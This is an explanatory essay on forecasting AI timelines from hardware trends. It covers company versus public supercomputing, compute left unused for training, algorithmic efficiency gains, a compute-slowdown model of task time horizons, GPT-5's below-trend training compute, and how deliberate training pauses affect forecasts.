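Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The speed of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading government and university machines grew 1.9-fold. El Capitan, the fastest public machine, had 22% of the speed of Colossus, the fastest company machine. If both trends continued, the leading public machine would be less than 4% as fast as the leading company machine in 2030, so a timeline for academic research would need a different trend from one for company research.

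Location also matters. The United States had about 75% of the computing in the data set, and China had 15%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes a November 2026 report on Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The world's largest site in August 2024 had about the same capacity as Horinger, so a developer with only Horinger would be about two years behind.

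The owner of the largest machine rarely uses all of it for one job. Three companies share Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments rather than for training its final models or serving users. From 2019 to 2025, the leading company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A forecaster who assumes the whole machine is available for training will be about two and a half years too early.

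### Algorithms and the computing need

The amount of computing required is often the least certain number in a timeline. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's speed, for instance, span a factor of 10,000. The requirement also falls over time, because researchers find ways to get the same result with less computing.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls about 3.5-fold a year. It describes this as consistent with *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computing needed halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold fall each year.

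The table shows how long it takes to close a 10,000-fold gap between the computing available and the computing needed.

| Yearly fall in the need | Computing grows fourfold a year | Computing grows twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 1.8-fold | 4.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 3.5-fold | 3.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.0 years | 3.9 years |

Leaving algorithmic progress out of a hardware-based timeline can double or triple the predicted wait. The exact rate of that progress matters less within the range of estimates, at least while computing power grows quickly.

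The right-hand column may be too optimistic, however, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which this is the main constraint. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If a model's time horizon is a power of its effective computing, then:

**growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training computing + growth of algorithmic efficiency)**

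The constant γ says how strongly ability responds to effective computing. In the long run, their model makes algorithmic efficiency grow in proportion to the computing used for experiments:

**growth of algorithmic efficiency = *k* × growth of experimental computing**

If the compute used for training and the compute used for experiments both grow at the rate *g*, the time horizon grows at γ(1 + *k*)*g*. Halving *g* halves the time horizon's growth rate, because algorithmic progress slows along with hardware growth. On a logarithmic scale, *g* halves when compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold. A task that would have taken 3.5 years to reach then takes seven, not the 4.7 in the table.

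Under OpenAI's forecast of its spending, computing grows at the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. With this slowdown, the model projects that an AI system able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown.

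The evidence for the model is limited. It predicts a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training computing on logarithmic scales for AI models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues found a roughly straight line in two families of AI models, but with some levelling off at the top. They also assume that researchers' labour is not a constraint. If AI systems could do the research themselves and find better algorithms without more computing, a slowdown in hardware would matter much less.

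### Computing that goes unused

GPT-5 shows that a forecast based on a hardware trend can be wrong even when the trend itself is right. Each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

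The reason was the new kind of later training, which by Epoch's rough estimate let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. To illustrate with round numbers, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and competitors were catching up.

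A prediction of GPT-5's training computing based on the trend would have been far too high. But the lower figure didn't mean progress was over, since GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many tasks, including coding. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 also fell below the trend. They used less than three times GPT-4's training computing, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold over the period. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

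A company could also leave its machines idle on purpose. For example, a developer might find in a test that its newest model behaves dangerously and stop training until it has better safeguards.

A two-week pause in training would hardly affect a timeline, since it is about a twentieth of the nine months leading machines take to double their speed. If the pause had no fixed end date, nobody could calculate its effect from a growth rate. A forecaster can allow for such decisions only by giving some probability to a long delay. Hardware data can't be used to estimate that probability, because a chart of installed computing would look the same whether or not anyone was training on the chips.
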